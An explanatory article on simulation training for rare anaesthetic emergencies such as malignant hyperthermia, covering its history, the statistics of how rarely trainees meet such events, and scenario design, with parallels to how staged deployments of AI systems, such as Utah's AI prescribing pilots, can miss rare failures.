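# Simulation training and testing for rare emergencies, in medicine and for AI systems

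## What simulated emergencies are and where they came from

Simulation training lets people rehearse emergencies without hurting anyone, by using a mannequin, an actor or a computer program in place of the patient. Medicine uses it for events that a doctor may not meet for years but must handle well the first time. Engineers similarly place AI systems in artificial situations to see how they behave in circumstances that seldom arise in ordinary use.

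Malignant hyperthermia is a standard medical example. It is an inherited reaction to the gases that keep a patient asleep during surgery and to succinylcholine, a muscle relaxant. The drugs trigger an uncontrolled release of calcium in the skeletal muscles. The muscles stiffen and burn energy, carbon dioxide and acid build up in the blood, and body temperature can pass 40 °C. *JSA guideline for management of malignant hyperthermia in 2025* (Tsutsumi, Nagasaka and colleagues, 2026) reports that the reaction killed 70 to 80 per cent of the people who had it in the 1960s. Among patients who receive dantrolene, which suppresses the calcium release, the death rate is now 10 per cent or less.

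Patients need dantrolene quickly. *Rapid Dantrolene Administration with Body Temperature Monitoring Is Associated with Decreased Mortality*, a study of Japanese cases, cites reports that the risk of complications grows 1.6-fold with every 30 minutes between the first sign and the drug, and reaches 100 per cent once the delay exceeds 50 minutes. The drug is also slow to prepare. In the form available in Japan, each vial holds 20 milligrams, which someone must dissolve in 60 millilitres of water and shake until clear. A 70-kilogram patient needs seven vials at the starting dose that Tsutsumi and colleagues prefer. Meanwhile, other people have to stop the gas, cool the patient and get the surgeon to finish.

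A 60-year-old man at the Mayo Clinic in Minnesota was having an artery in his neck cleared when the carbon dioxide in his breath began to rise. The anaesthesia team did not recognise the cause and turned up his ventilator, a sensible response to the ordinary causes. Three hours into the anaesthetic, his carbon dioxide had reached 100 mmHg (anything unexplained above 55 is a warning sign) and his temperature 40.8 °C. The team gave him dantrolene and cooled him. Both readings returned to normal within half an hour, and he recovered fully. In *Dantrolene use across surgical and medical care at Mayo Clinic*, Cho, Weingarten and colleagues (2025) found nine confirmed cases of malignant hyperthermia, including his, in 885,127 general anaesthetics between January 2010 and June 2024, or about one in 98,000. All nine patients recovered. Their histories gave little warning, as four of them had already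 had the same kind of drugs without trouble, one of them thirteen times.

Malignant hyperthermia is hard to prepare for because it is both a *critical event* and a *tail event*. A critical event is a sudden situation in which actions in the next few minutes determine whether serious harm follows. A tail event is so rare that it seldom or never occurs in ordinary operation during a trial period. Many events are only one of the two. Cardiac arrest is critical, but hospital teams see it often enough to learn from real patients. A rare disease that unfolds over months is a tail event, but it leaves doctors time to look things up.

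### Why a trainee may never see one

In the United States, a new doctor becomes an anaesthetist through residency, several years of supervised work between medical school and independent practice. The Accreditation Council for Graduate Medical Education sets the rules, and the current version (ACGME, 2026) requires 36 months of training in clinical anaesthesia on top of 12 months in general clinical skills. Supervision loosens in steps as the resident shows ability. Under "direct" supervision, the senior doctor is present for the key parts of the work. Under "indirect" supervision, the senior doctor is elsewhere but immediately available. Under "oversight", the senior doctor reviews the resident's care afterwards.

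Residents must also reach minimum numbers of certain cases, including 20 caesarean sections, 20 heart operations and 100 patients under the age of 12. The number of real cases a trainee handles under supervision is called *case volume*, and these minimums can guarantee it only for common operations and broad groups of patients. ACGME requires 20 patients with complex, immediately life-threatening conditions, but it sets no minimum for malignant hyperthermia. It could hardly set one, because a hospital the size of Mayo's has only one case every year or two.

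Neville, Almeida and colleagues (2025) recruited 30 residents in Brazil, half of them in their third year, for *Evaluation of anesthesiology residents in the diagnosis and control of malignant hyperthermia*. Only three had ever encountered a confirmed or suspected case of the condition. A resident can therefore meet every minimum requirement, satisfy every supervisor and still encounter a first case only after training, as the most senior anaesthetist in the room.

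### Forms of simulation

In *History of Anesthesia Simulation*, Torsher (2018) uses "simulation" broadly, for any exercise in which participants carry out an action as well as think about it. Participants act in an imitation of a real situation, and their mistakes harm nobody.

Most people picture a simulated emergency as a mannequin in a mock operating room. Neville and colleagues built one of these rooms in São Paulo, with an anaesthesia machine, monitors, a defibrillator and a mannequin that breathes and has a pulse. Trained students played the surgeon, the nurse, the nursing assistant and the intensive care doctor, while residents treated an imaginary young woman having urgent orthopaedic surgery. Her carbon dioxide and heart rate climbed and her muscles stiffened. The readings then improved or worsened depending on what the residents did. A *scenario* is a scripted situation like this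 one, with a starting state, events, and rules for how the simulated world responds.

Actors can also play the patient. Medical schools have long used them to teach students how to talk to patients and examine them, and they suit any task where the conversation is the hard part.

A part-task trainer is a model of one piece of the work, such as a plastic head and throat on which a beginner practises placing a breathing tube. It lets learners repeat a single skill cheaply. It lacks the variety of living anatomy, and Torsher treats it as preparation that helps learners get more from later work with patients. Some trainers exist only on a screen, as do whole simulated cases that a learner manages with a keyboard and mouse.

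Drills can also take place in a real ward or operating theatre, which is called *in situ* simulation. Staff work with their usual colleagues and equipment, in the room where the emergency would happen. These drills are awkward to plan because they have to fit around real patients, and the simulation equipment sometimes fails when it is moved.

These forms differ in *fidelity*, which is how closely a simulation matches reality in the respects that matter for the task. A plastic throat needs accurate anatomy because learners have to work through it by hand. When a team practises dividing up the work in a malignant hyperthermia crisis, the mannequin's throat hardly matters, but a monitor that responds believably to treatment is very important. Torsher quotes an aviation maxim that one should use only as much simulation as the learning objective requires, and adds, as a practical reason, that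 sophisticated equipment breaks more often.

### From Sim One to the crisis course

The best-known early mannequin, Resusci Anne, was introduced in 1960 by Asmund Laerdal, a Norwegian toymaker. It was passive and used for practising mouth-to-mouth breathing. In 1964, Stephen Abrahamson, a medical educator, and Samuel Denson, the chief of anaesthesiology at the University of Southern California, conceived a computer-controlled mannequin that responded to treatment. They unveiled it as Sim One in March 1967.

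Sim One was a head, torso and arms on an operating table, with the machinery underneath and the controls in separate consoles. It could detect injected drugs and respond to ten of them. Its pupils reacted to light, it could vomit, and its skin could turn from pink to blue to grey. Torsher notes that commercial mannequins still lacked some of these features half a century later. Yet only one Sim One was built, and it went out of use in 1975 for lack of spare parts. Torsher attributes this partly to the cost and bulk of the electronics and partly to timing. Pressure for safer care and limits on trainees' working hours came later, and gave hospitals a reason to want practice that did not depend on which patients arrived.

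Cheap microcomputers brought the idea back in the 1980s. At Stanford, David Gaba and Abe DeAnda built a simulated operating room from off-the-shelf components. *A comprehensive anesthesia simulation environment* (1988) describes how the system fed artificial heart tracings, blood pressures and other signals into standard monitoring equipment, so that the anaesthetist worked with the instruments of an ordinary operation. Gaba and DeAnda first meant the simulator as a research tool.

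At the same time, a group at the University of Florida was building a training simulator on a different principle. To lower the mannequin's blood pressure, the operator had to give it a cause, such as blood loss or a weakened heart, and a mathematical model of the body calculated the effects. In Laerdal's cheaper SimMan, which went on sale in 2000, the instructor set the vital signs directly. A model can respond consistently to treatments nobody planned for, provided the model is right. When an instructor sets the vital signs, the patient's realism depends on how well the instructor judges what a real body would do.

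Gaba's group borrowed from the airlines to decide what people should practise in the realistic room. On 28 December 1978, the crew of United Airlines Flight 173 noticed a problem with the landing gear while approaching Portland, Oregon. The captain put the aircraft into a holding pattern and worked on the gear for about an hour. The first officer and the flight engineer hinted repeatedly that fuel was running low, but the captain did not grasp this until the engines began to fail. The aircraft crashed in a suburb several miles short of the runway, and ten of the 189 people aboard died.

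All the information the captain needed was already in the cockpit. After the crash, the US National Transportation Safety Board urged airlines to train crews in managing the people and information around them, and NASA held a workshop on how to do it. United started the first comprehensive programme in 1981. The training, first called "cockpit" and later "crew" resource management, kept the captain in command but taught junior crew to speak up and captains to listen. The Mayo case was somewhat similar, in that the rising carbon dioxide was visible on the monitor but the team kept correcting the number without asking what was causing it.

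According to Stanford Anesthesiology, Gaba and Steve Howard adapted the aviation principles to anaesthesia in 1990 as *crisis resource management*, the teamwork and decision skills for handling an emergency. The first two trial courses ran in Palo Alto in the autumn of 1990, according to Gaba's *Simulator Training in Anesthesia Growing Rapidly* (1995). They consisted mainly of realistic scenarios, each followed by a *debriefing*, a guided discussion in which participants examined what they had done and why. A team from Harvard's hospitals took the course in 1991 and opened a dedicated centre in Boston in January 1994, where 262 physicians took the course in the first year. Toronto followed in 1995. Simulation became compulsory for American anaesthesia residents in July 2011, with a minimum of one simulated experience a year, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Anesthesiology Residency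 Programs to Include Required Simulation Training*. The 2026 rules keep the same minimum.

### Training, assessment and finding faults

Hospitals use simulated emergencies for three purposes, often in the same room and with the same mannequin, which makes them easy to confuse.

The aim of training is to make participants better at handling emergencies. They can learn a lot from a session that goes badly if the debriefing helps them understand why, and an instructor may reasonably give a stuck team a hint.

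Assessment is meant to show what someone can already do, so hints spoil the result. Every candidate has to face comparable conditions, and someone has to decide what counts as a pass. Israel has included simulation in its national board examination for anaesthetists since 2002, and Torsher reports that the simulation measured parts of performance that the written and oral exams could not.

The third purpose is to find faults in the workplace, whether in the building, the equipment or the protocol. Torsher describes a hospital whose staff ran simulated cases in a new unit before it opened and found several problems in time to deal with them. Cieniewicz and Trzebicki (2023), in *Malignant hyperthermia in Poland*, surveyed 238 anaesthesia departments and found that 48 stocked dantrolene, the drug that treats malignant hyperthermia. Only 38 of the hospitals could give it within five minutes of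 suspecting a reaction. Even a skilled anaesthetist can do little without the drug, and a session in a well-stocked simulation centre would not reveal that a hospital lacks it.

Suppose a team takes twenty minutes to give dantrolene in a drill because the drug is in a locked store on another floor. If the drill is for training, the team can discuss the delay afterwards. If it is an assessment, counting the delay against the candidates is unfair, because they did not choose where the drug is kept. If it is an inspection of the workplace, the delay is the most valuable result of the day. Whoever runs a session therefore has to decide its purpose beforehand, and a record of attendance at a training course is no evidence that the participants would pass a test.

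### The same gap in AI systems

A *staged deployment* is the release of an AI system in steps, with human checks reduced as it performs well. A person might approve every action at first, then review each one after it is taken, then review only a sample. This is a kind of supervised practice, similar to a medical residency. Both have the same weakness, because the decision to relax the checks depends on which cases happened to come up. If a dangerous situation occurs once in 100,000 cases, a trial of a few thousand will probably not include it, and a clean record in that trial is almost no evidence of how the system would handle it.

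The gap is more serious for AI systems because they can handle so many cases. An anaesthetist may never see malignant hyperthermia in a whole career. A widely used AI system can handle more cases in a month than a doctor does in a lifetime, so a rare event that was missing from its trial is likely to occur soon after release, when fewer people are checking. Medicine responded to a similar gap by staging the cases that trainees did not meet in supervised practice. It is an open question whether simulated cases can do the same for an AI system well enough for a responsible body to certify how it will behave in an event that nobody has yet seen it face.

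## Working out which events supervised practice will not supply

A training programme can estimate in advance which emergencies its trainees will probably miss. The calculation needs two numbers: *p*, the chance that the event happens in any one case, and *n*, the trainee's case volume. Each case has a chance of 1 − p of passing without the event. If the cases are independent of each other, the chance that all *n* of them pass without it is (1 − p)^n. The chance of meeting the event at least once is therefore

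1 − (1 − p)^n.

British audits provide good values of *p* for anaesthesia. For the seventh National Audit Project (NAP7), almost every NHS hospital in the UK spent a year reporting cardiac arrests that happened around the time of surgery. The Royal College of Anaesthetists' *NAP7 report on perioperative cardiac arrest* (2023) gives the total as 881 in 2.71 million anaesthetics, about 1 in 3,000. Earlier projects in the series, summarised in Kane and Kursumovic's *NAP7 Activity Survey*, found anaphylaxis (a severe allergic reaction) in 1 in 12,000 anaesthetics and a major complication of managing the airway in 1 in 22,000. About one in seven of the anaphylaxis cases led to cardiac arrest. For malignant hyperthermia, the Mayo Clinic's nine cases give a rate of about 1 in 98,000.

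The value of *n* depends on the job. Trainee nurse anaesthetists at the University of Iowa averaged between 1,107 and 1,145 cases each, according to its College of Nursing's *Average case numbers for select experiences for SRNA cohorts 2023-2025* (2025). *Operative experience in paediatric orthopaedics in UK trainees* reports that orthopaedic surgeons finishing their training in the UK had logged a median of 2,165 operations. Neither group consists of anaesthesia residents, but 2,000 cases is a reasonable round figure for a resident, and 1,100 is a cautious one.

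| Event | Rate per anaesthetic | Chance of at least one in 1,100 cases | Chance of at least one in 2,000 cases | Cases needed for an even chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiac arrest | 1 in 3,000 | 31% | 49% | 2,100 |
| Anaphylaxis | 1 in 12,000 | 9% | 15% | 8,300 |
| Major airway complication | 1 in 22,000 | 5% | 9% | 15,200 |
| Malignant hyperthermia | 1 in 98,000 | 1% | 2% | 68,000 |

Longer training would not solve this. A resident who handles 2,000 cases in three years would need more than 12 years at that rate to have a 50% chance of seeing a case of anaphylaxis, and about a century for malignant hyperthermia. Extra practice at common operations does not help much either. The University of Texas Medical Branch's *Typical Numbers of Cases and Procedures Completed During Residency* lists 191 caesarean sections for a typical resident, when the required minimum is 20.

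Readers of the table may also overestimate how much a trainee learns from one encounter. The chance of meeting at least two in 2,000 cases is only 14 per cent for cardiac arrest and about 1 per cent for anaphylaxis. The trainee will also often be helping someone else. A consultant, the most senior grade of British hospital doctor, was present at 73 per cent of the arrests in NAP7. This is good for the patient, but a resident can then attend an arrest without having to decide what to do.

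### How much the answer depends on the rate

The figure of 1 in 3,000 is an average over very different patients. The Royal College of Anaesthetists found about one arrest in 8,000 cases among patients without significant other illness, and one in 1,200 among frail older patients. Over 2,000 cases, the chance of seeing at least one arrest is about 22 per cent at the lower rate and 81 per cent at the higher one. A resident who works mostly in day surgery may therefore be much less likely to see an arrest than one with the same caseload in a unit that operates on frail patients.

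The method of counting matters even more. Besides keeping a year-long register of arrests, NAP7 asked anaesthetists at each hospital to record every case and any complications on four days. Kane and Kursumovic report 30 cardiac arrests and nine cases of anaphylaxis in 20,996 cases outside obstetrics. These rates, about 1 in 700 and 1 in 2,300, are several times higher than the audit rates. If they are right, a resident with 2,000 cases has a 94 per cent chance of seeing an arrest and a 58 per cent chance of seeing anaphylaxis.

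The gap is unlikely to be due to chance, because the audit rates fall outside the survey's margins of error. Hospitals may have failed to report some arrests to the register. Anaesthetists may also have classified some events differently on the day than a later review would have. In NAP7's register, a review panel decided that many arrests first attributed to anaphylaxis had other causes. A programme should therefore use both rates to calculate the chance that trainees will see an event in ordinary cases, and expect them to see it only if the lower rate also gives a high chance.

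The survey found no malignant hyperthermia at all. Whichever way anaesthetists count, it stays on the list of events to simulate.

### What residents have met in practice

Programmes can check the formula against what trainees remember. *Internal Medicine Residents' Exposure to and Confidence in Managing Hospital Acute Clinical Events* (Sclafani, Currier and colleagues, 2019) reports a May 2015 survey of residents at Massachusetts General Hospital. The researchers listed 50 sudden events that a graduate might have to manage, using the residency's curriculum, the national certification requirements and the hospital's own emergency calls. For each event, residents said whether they had never seen it, had managed it only on a mannequin, had helped a team with a real patient, or had taken the lead. Of 170 residents, 140 replied, including 49 in their final years.

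All 49 seniors had led the treatment of alcohol withdrawal, but 51 per cent had never encountered torsades de pointes, a fast and dangerous heart rhythm, in a real patient. That figure includes the 41 per cent who had encountered it only in simulation. About 20 per cent had helped a team treat it, and 29 per cent had led the treatment. For tension pneumothorax, in which air trapped in the chest squeezes the lungs and heart, 39 per cent had no experience with a real patient. On average, seniors had not taken the lead in 28 per cent of the 50 events.

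Sclafani and colleagues flagged eight of the 50 events because at least 15 per cent of seniors had never encountered them in a real patient. According to the formula, a resident with 2,000 cases has a 15 per cent chance of never encountering an event that happens about once in 1,050 cases. Any rarer event would go on the list, including all four emergencies in the table above.

The survey relied on residents' memories of several years of work, and the researchers had no patient records to check them against. The hospital is a large referral centre with unusually ill patients and an unusually full simulation programme, so the share of residents who had met an event only on a mannequin may be lower elsewhere. Residents' self-rated confidence rose with real experience, but this does not establish that they were competent, and earlier studies disagree about how well confidence tracks performance.

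Surveys that rely on memory can also count a single emergency many times. *NAP7 Individual Anaesthetists' Baseline Survey*, by Kursumovic, Cook and colleagues, reports responses from 10,746 British anaesthetists and anaesthesia associates. In the previous two years, 46 per cent had been involved in at least one cardiac arrest around surgery and 52 per cent in none. Over their careers, 85 per cent had managed or helped with one. The two-year figure is much higher than caseload alone would predict. The UK's 2.71 million anaesthetics a year come to about 180 for each of its 15,000 or so anaesthetists. At one arrest per 3,000 anaesthetics, each anaesthetist would have an 11 per cent chance of an arrest in two years. Part of the difference probably arises because people come from other rooms to help with an arrest, and all of them could answer yes.

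Three of the 30 Brazilian residents in Neville and colleagues' study had encountered malignant hyperthermia, although the formula predicts fewer than one. This may be because Neville and colleagues also asked about suspected cases, which are probably more common than confirmed ones.

Hospital records do not depend on memory, and they show large differences between residents that an average caseload conceals. *Variation in Case Exposure During Internal Medicine Residency* followed 793 residents through 143,632 admissions at five hospitals over ten academic years. Even within the same programme, residents differed substantially in how many patients they saw and how ill those patients were. *Comparing Anesthesiology Residency Training Structure and Requirements in Seven Different Countries* reports that every trainee in one American anaesthesia residency exceeded the required minimums, yet their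 case numbers varied two- to three-fold.

Suppose half of a programme's residents handle 1,000 cases each and the other half handle 3,000. The average is still 2,000, but a resident's chance of meeting a cardiac arrest is 28 per cent in the first group and 63 per cent in the second. A programme should therefore do the calculation for the residents with the fewest cases.

Another problem, besides unequal caseloads, is that the formula assumes every case is equally likely to become an emergency. *Substantial Variation Exists in Clinical Exposure to Chief Complaints Among Residents* notes that emergency medicine residents partly choose their own patients. A resident who avoids the sickest people can finish with a full logbook but a much lower chance of having seen a rare emergency.

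Better records would at least show which events each resident has missed. Residents in the United States usually enter their own cases by hand. In *Automating Anesthesiology Resident Case Logs Reduces Reporting Variability*, Douglas, Leeper and colleagues used software to find the cases instead, and it found significantly more in most categories. MPOG, a network of hospitals that pools anaesthesia records, has a proposal for dashboards that would track each resident's exposure to particular events, such as a massive blood transfusion. These dashboards would show the gaps, but a training programme cannot schedule an emergency to fill one. As an MPOG presentation on education points out, nobody can easily predict which cases will go wrong and send the right resident to them.

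### What a clean record is worth

A doctor or an AI system that has handled *n* cases without a failure may still have a true failure rate above zero. The same arithmetic can be used in reverse to work out how high that rate could be.

If the true rate is *p*, the chance of a clean record is (1 − p)^n. A common convention is to rule out any rate that would produce such a record less than 5 per cent of the time. The highest rate that survives satisfies

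(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996. When *p* is small, ln(1 − p) is approximately −p, so *p*, the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate after no failures in *n* cases, is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. A single failure would raise the bound to about 4.7/n.

A survey that finds no cases of a rare event can reveal little about how often the event happens. NAP7 found no malignant hyperthermia in 20,996 patients. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.4 per 10,000, and Kane and Kursumovic, using a slightly more cautious method, give 1.8. The rate at the Mayo Clinic was about 0.1 per 10,000. The survey result was therefore compatible with a rate up to 18 times the likely real one, and also with a rate of zero.

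Utah is now running a staged deployment to which the rule applies directly. In October 2026, a company called Nolla Health began a pilot in which an AI system prescribes acne treatment to adults without an office visit. ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) describes three stages:

- For the first 100 patients, two physicians independently approve every prescription before it goes out.
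- For up to 500 patients, the AI system issues prescriptions directly, and a physician reviews every case afterwards.
- After that, a physician reviews a 10 per cent sample each month, as well as every case with a side effect or an escalation.

ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) gives the same figure of 500 patients for the second stage but differs on the other two, with one physician approving prescriptions in the first and weekly sampling in the third. To move up a stage, the company needs at least 95 per cent agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state.

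If the closest review ends at the 500th patient and nobody has been seriously harmed, the upper bound is 3/500, or 0.6 per cent. An AI system that seriously harmed one patient in 167 would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of treating 500 patients without seriously harming any. (If the 500 come on top of the first 100, the bound is 0.5 per cent.) The decision to stop approving prescriptions in advance comes after only 100 patients, when the bound is 3 per cent.

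The agreement target allows more errors than the target for serious harm. An AI system can pass while disagreeing with physicians in 5 per cent of cases, which would mean that 25 of 500 patients received a prescription a physician would not have chosen. The company reports more than 96 per cent agreement in earlier real cases.

For acne, these numbers may be good enough. The pilot excludes severe acne and drugs taken by mouth, and the AI system can choose only from treatments the company approved beforehand. These restrictions are a reason to expect very little serious harm, even without the pilot's results. The 0.6 per cent figure is based only on the 500 clean cases and doesn't take the restrictions into account. The same record would be poor evidence of safety for a medicine that can kill at the wrong dose.

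Utah's contract with the company, the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), waives certain state rules for twelve months and states that the waiver is not an endorsement or approval of the technology.

An earlier Utah pilot, in which an AI system from Doctronic renews prescriptions for chronic conditions, shows how easily people can overinterpret a short record. Physicians check the system's first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards, according to *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, from Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute. A clean record over all 1,250 would give an upper bound of 0.24 per cent. When the state's medical licensing board challenged the pilot, the AI office declined to suspend it and described the system as "operating safely at the standard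 of care", according to the law firm Hooper Lundy. The office also pointed out that licensed physicians were overseeing the current phase. But while physicians are correcting mistakes before they reach patients, the absence of harm reflects the combined work of the AI system and the physicians. To judge the AI system alone, the state would need to know how often the physicians had stepped in.

The rule of three also assumes that someone would notice every failure, that future patients will resemble past ones, and that the AI system stays the same. If any of these is false, the true failure rate can be higher than the bound.

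### Testing the response to a rare event

A low overall failure rate can hide complete failure in a rare emergency. An AI system might mishandle every case of anaphylaxis but manage every other anaesthetic perfectly. With anaphylaxis occurring in 1 in 12,000 cases, the system would have an 85 per cent chance of getting through 2,000 cases without a failure, and a 96 per cent chance of getting through 500, because it would probably not encounter anaphylaxis at all.

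Only patients who have anaphylaxis count towards a test of how the system responds to it. By the rule of three, showing that the system fails in fewer than 10 per cent of them takes about 30 such patients with no failures. At a rate of 1 in 12,000 anaesthetics, that means about 360,000 anaesthetics. A 10 per cent failure rate is a lenient standard for an emergency that can kill, and lowering the bound to 1 per cent would take 300 patients and 3.6 million anaesthetics.

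Collecting thirty cases of malignant hyperthermia would be even harder, because it would take about 2.9 million anaesthetics. The Mayo Clinic would need nearly half a century to perform that many. The UK would need a little over a year, if every hospital used the same AI system and reported every case.

Testing on real patients could also harm them. If the system failed in half of its anaphylaxis cases, the failures would most likely appear within the first few cases, but patients would be harmed before anyone knew. A simulation centre can stage 30 cases of anaphylaxis without hurting anyone, and engineers have statistical methods that need fewer trials in a simulator. The 10 per cent bound would then hold for simulated anaphylaxis, and applying it to real patients would need separate evidence.

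### Copies of one model

Sample sizes like these are too small to assess an individual doctor, but not always too small to assess an AI system. Suppose 100 residents each handle 2,000 cases. Together they will meet about 17 cases of anaphylaxis, but around 85 of the residents will meet none, and a colleague's success is no evidence of how those residents would cope. If 100 copies of one AI model handle the same 200,000 cases, all 17 are tests of the same model.

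Software can also build up cases quickly. *Nolla Health Gets $4.5M To Bring AI-Powered Dermatology Care Model to US* (Ostertag, 2025) reports that Nolla treated more than 50,000 patients in Norway in six months. At that pace, a service reaches its 500th patient in under two days. Utah's pilot slows this down by requiring at least four weeks in the first stage and eight in the second. A regulator with access to all of a company's cases could keep tightening its estimate long after the formal review ended, if someone was still looking for failures.

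The experience of many copies of an AI model can be combined as evidence about the model, but the copies do not necessarily learn from it. Someone has to collect the cases, notice what went wrong and change the model. The changed model is in some respects a new system, so the old record is evidence about it only to the extent that it behaves like the old model.

Copies of an AI model also share its faults. Suppose that one anaesthetist in ten would mishandle anaphylaxis. The UK's 2.71 million anaesthetics a year should produce about 226 cases, of which about 23 would be mishandled. Now suppose that copies of a single AI model give all the anaesthetics, and that the model has a one-in-ten chance of having the same fault. The expected number of mishandled cases is still about 23, but the actual number will be either none or all 226.

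Calling for help also works differently for a model than for a doctor. If two anaesthetists each have a one-in-ten chance of missing the diagnosis, and their mistakes are independent, both will miss it only once in a hundred cases. A second copy of the same model, looking at the same monitor, is likely to repeat the first copy's mistake. Doctors can also share a blind spot, because they learn from the same textbooks, and copies of a model can give different answers when they receive different information. Still, a hospital that relies on one model for its anaesthetics would be wise to have a person answer the call for help.

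## Building, running and repeating a simulated emergency

A simulated case occupies a room and several staff for most of an hour, so a programme cannot stage every emergency that its trainees will probably miss. The best ones to stage are those that leave little time to act and for which experts already agree on the treatment.

Training people on only one or two emergencies would cost less, but it may not prepare them equally well for the rest. In an early experiment described in APSF (2000), the newsletter of the Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation, people who had trained on simulated malignant hyperthermia handled a later simulated case of it better than people who had trained on simulated anaphylaxis. Both groups had used a simulator, so the advantage probably came from practising that particular emergency.

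### Setting the objectives

The next step is to write down what participants should be able to do by the end, because the objectives determine which details of the case matter. Two published scripts for malignant hyperthermia differ mainly because their objectives differ.

*Malignant Hyperthermia* (Quick, Murthy and colleagues, 2017) describes a simulated case from the University of Toledo for people new to anaesthesia. The patient is a 12-year-old boy having a hernia repaired. The learners have to recognise malignant hyperthermia and tell it apart from other conditions, so the first signs are faint and the actors behave as if nothing were wrong.

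The other script is *Malignant Hyperthermia*, from AORN, the American association of operating-room nurses. Its objectives are communicating with the team, mixing dantrolene correctly, and carrying out the immediate steps on a checklist. Diagnosis isn't among them, and the script lets an actor announce it. This is sensible for a team that needs to practise the treatment, but a good performance would not show that the team could have spotted the problem unaided.

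Objectives also determine the props. A labelled syringe is enough to represent dantrolene if the objective is to order the drug at the right moment. If the objective is to prepare it, participants need vials, sterile water and large syringes. Quick and colleagues cite an earlier finding that up to 45 per cent of participants in simulations mixed the drug incorrectly.

### Writing the patient's course

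The script then has to specify what happens to the patient, when, and how each treatment changes it. *Assessment of Clinical Performance During Simulated Crises* (Gaba, Howard and colleagues, 1998) contains an outline that later groups have adapted. In it, a healthy patient is having keyhole surgery on a knee. The patient has already received succinylcholine and is breathing isoflurane, an anaesthetic gas, and both drugs can set off the reaction.

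| Approximate time | What happens to the patient | What the team notices or does |
|---|---|---|
| 0–5 minutes | Nothing changes | The anaesthetist settles in and sees normal readings |
| 5–15 minutes | Heart rate climbs to 100–120 and blood pressure rises. Carbon dioxide production doubles or triples. Temperature climbs from about 36 to 42 °C. Frequent extra heartbeats begin | The monitor shows the changes, and the surgeon remarks in passing that the leg is stiff |
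| About 15 minutes | The reaction is fully developed | A typical team makes the diagnosis |
| 15–30 minutes | Dantrolene starts to reverse every abnormality. Cooling slows the rise in temperature. Lidocaine, a heart-rhythm drug, removes the extra heartbeats | The team stops the isoflurane, ventilates hard with pure oxygen, gives dantrolene and cools the patient |

The quiet opening gives participants time to learn what is normal for this patient and stops them from treating the first number on the screen as the start of the crisis.

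The outline specifies how much carbon dioxide the body produces, and the reading on the monitor follows from that. In a steady state, the level in the lungs is roughly proportional to production divided by ventilation. A normal reading is about 40 mmHg. If production doubles and ventilation stays the same, the reading rises to about 80, the figure Gaba and colleagues give. If the anaesthetist then increases ventilation by half, the reading falls to about 53, just under the 55 that should raise suspicion. Doubling the ventilation instead returns it to about 40.

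The simulated patient can therefore lead participants into the same mistake as the team at the Mayo Clinic, who turned up the ventilator without recognising the cause. The clue is how much ventilation the patient needs to keep the number down. If an instructor simply typed "80" into the mannequin's controls, the number would no longer respond to the ventilator, and participants could wrongly learn that turning it up does nothing.

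The responses to treatment in the last row are also useful for teaching. Lidocaine and cooling each improve one sign while the reaction continues, and only dantrolene reverses all the signs. A participant who treats the readings one by one will see a brief improvement and then further deterioration, much as with a real patient.

Some events can instead happen at a set time. Gaba and colleagues wrote a companion scenario in which a patient with heart disease goes into cardiac arrest at minute 15, whatever heart drugs the anaesthetist has already given. The arrest continues until the team has performed adequate chest compressions, given adrenaline and delivered a shock. Every team therefore faces the same crisis, but a participant who treated the early warning signs well could reasonably feel cheated, and might conclude that the treatment was wrong.

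Participants will also do things the writer did not expect. They may stop the isoflurane at minute eight, give half the dose of dantrolene, or never make the diagnosis. Gaba and colleagues treated their times as typical of an average run rather than as an exact schedule. The mannequin's operator needs at least a rule for each likely deviation, or the patient's outcome will depend on who the operator is. Rehearsals help to find gaps in the rules. Before any resident took part in the Brazilian malignant hyperthermia study, Neville and colleagues held four rehearsals over four weeks, each with a different senior anaesthetist.

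### Scripting the actors and briefing the participants

In Gaba and colleagues' malignant hyperthermia scenario, the surgeon has to mention that the patient's leg is stiff, because an ordinary mannequin's leg cannot stiffen. The scenario writer should script the wording and timing of this remark. "This leg's very stiff" leaves participants to interpret the sign themselves, whereas "Could this be malignant hyperthermia?" would give them the answer. If the surgeon forgets the line, participants miss a sign that a real patient would have shown.

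Actors can also make the case harder in realistic ways. In the Toledo script, the surgeon notices that the boy's abdomen is rigid and asks for more sedation. Learners who respond by turning up the isoflurane give him more of the drug that is harming him.

A simulation also needs to limit what helpers can do. In a Toronto study, *Value of Debriefing during Simulated Crisis Management* (Savoldelli, Naik and colleagues, 2006), an investigator played a second anaesthetist who carried out any task the participant assigned but offered no diagnosis or advice. This let participants practise delegating while preventing the helper from resolving the emergency for them.

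The briefing has to cover anything about the simulator that could be mistaken for part of the emergency. Participants need to know where to feel for a pulse, how to give a drug, which signs the mannequin cannot show, and how to ask about them. Neville and colleagues spent five minutes on this. Savoldelli and colleagues held an introductory hour on crisis management, then let residents get used to the mannequin and the anaesthesia machine. Aguirre (2026), in *High-Stakes, High-Fidelity Simulation*, describes a scripted 20-minute briefing for pairs of trainee nurse anaesthetists. A longer briefing takes up teaching time, but without one, participants may spend the first minutes of the crisis working out how to use the mannequin.

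### Running the case

According to Gaba, the original crisis resource management course concentrated on leadership, teamwork, dividing up the work, communication, using every available source of information and help, and constantly reassessing the patient.

Suppose it is minute eight of the knee operation. The anaesthetist has turned up the ventilator, but the patient's carbon dioxide is still climbing. Crisis resource management teaches the anaesthetist to call for help now, before the diagnosis is clear, because help takes time to arrive and a false alarm does little harm. Gandotra and Santos (2024), in *Nontechnical Skills and Crisis Resource Management in the Operating Room*, regard an early call for help as the most important influence on a patient's outcome in a crisis. They cite no study for that ranking, but the advice is reasonable for a condition that becomes more dangerous with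 every half-hour of delay.

Beginners find it hard to recognise and declare an emergency. Quick and colleagues ran their scenario with 24 medical students who had two weeks' experience of anaesthesia. The students typically took eight to ten minutes to recognise the early signs. Even then, most hesitated to involve the operating-room staff, and none asked the surgeon to stop.

Once help arrives, someone has to lead. In the knee case, the leader states the diagnosis aloud, tells the surgeon to finish, makes sure the isoflurane is off, and then steps back. Gandotra and Santos advise leaders to keep their hands free, since a person searching for a vein cannot also watch the monitor.

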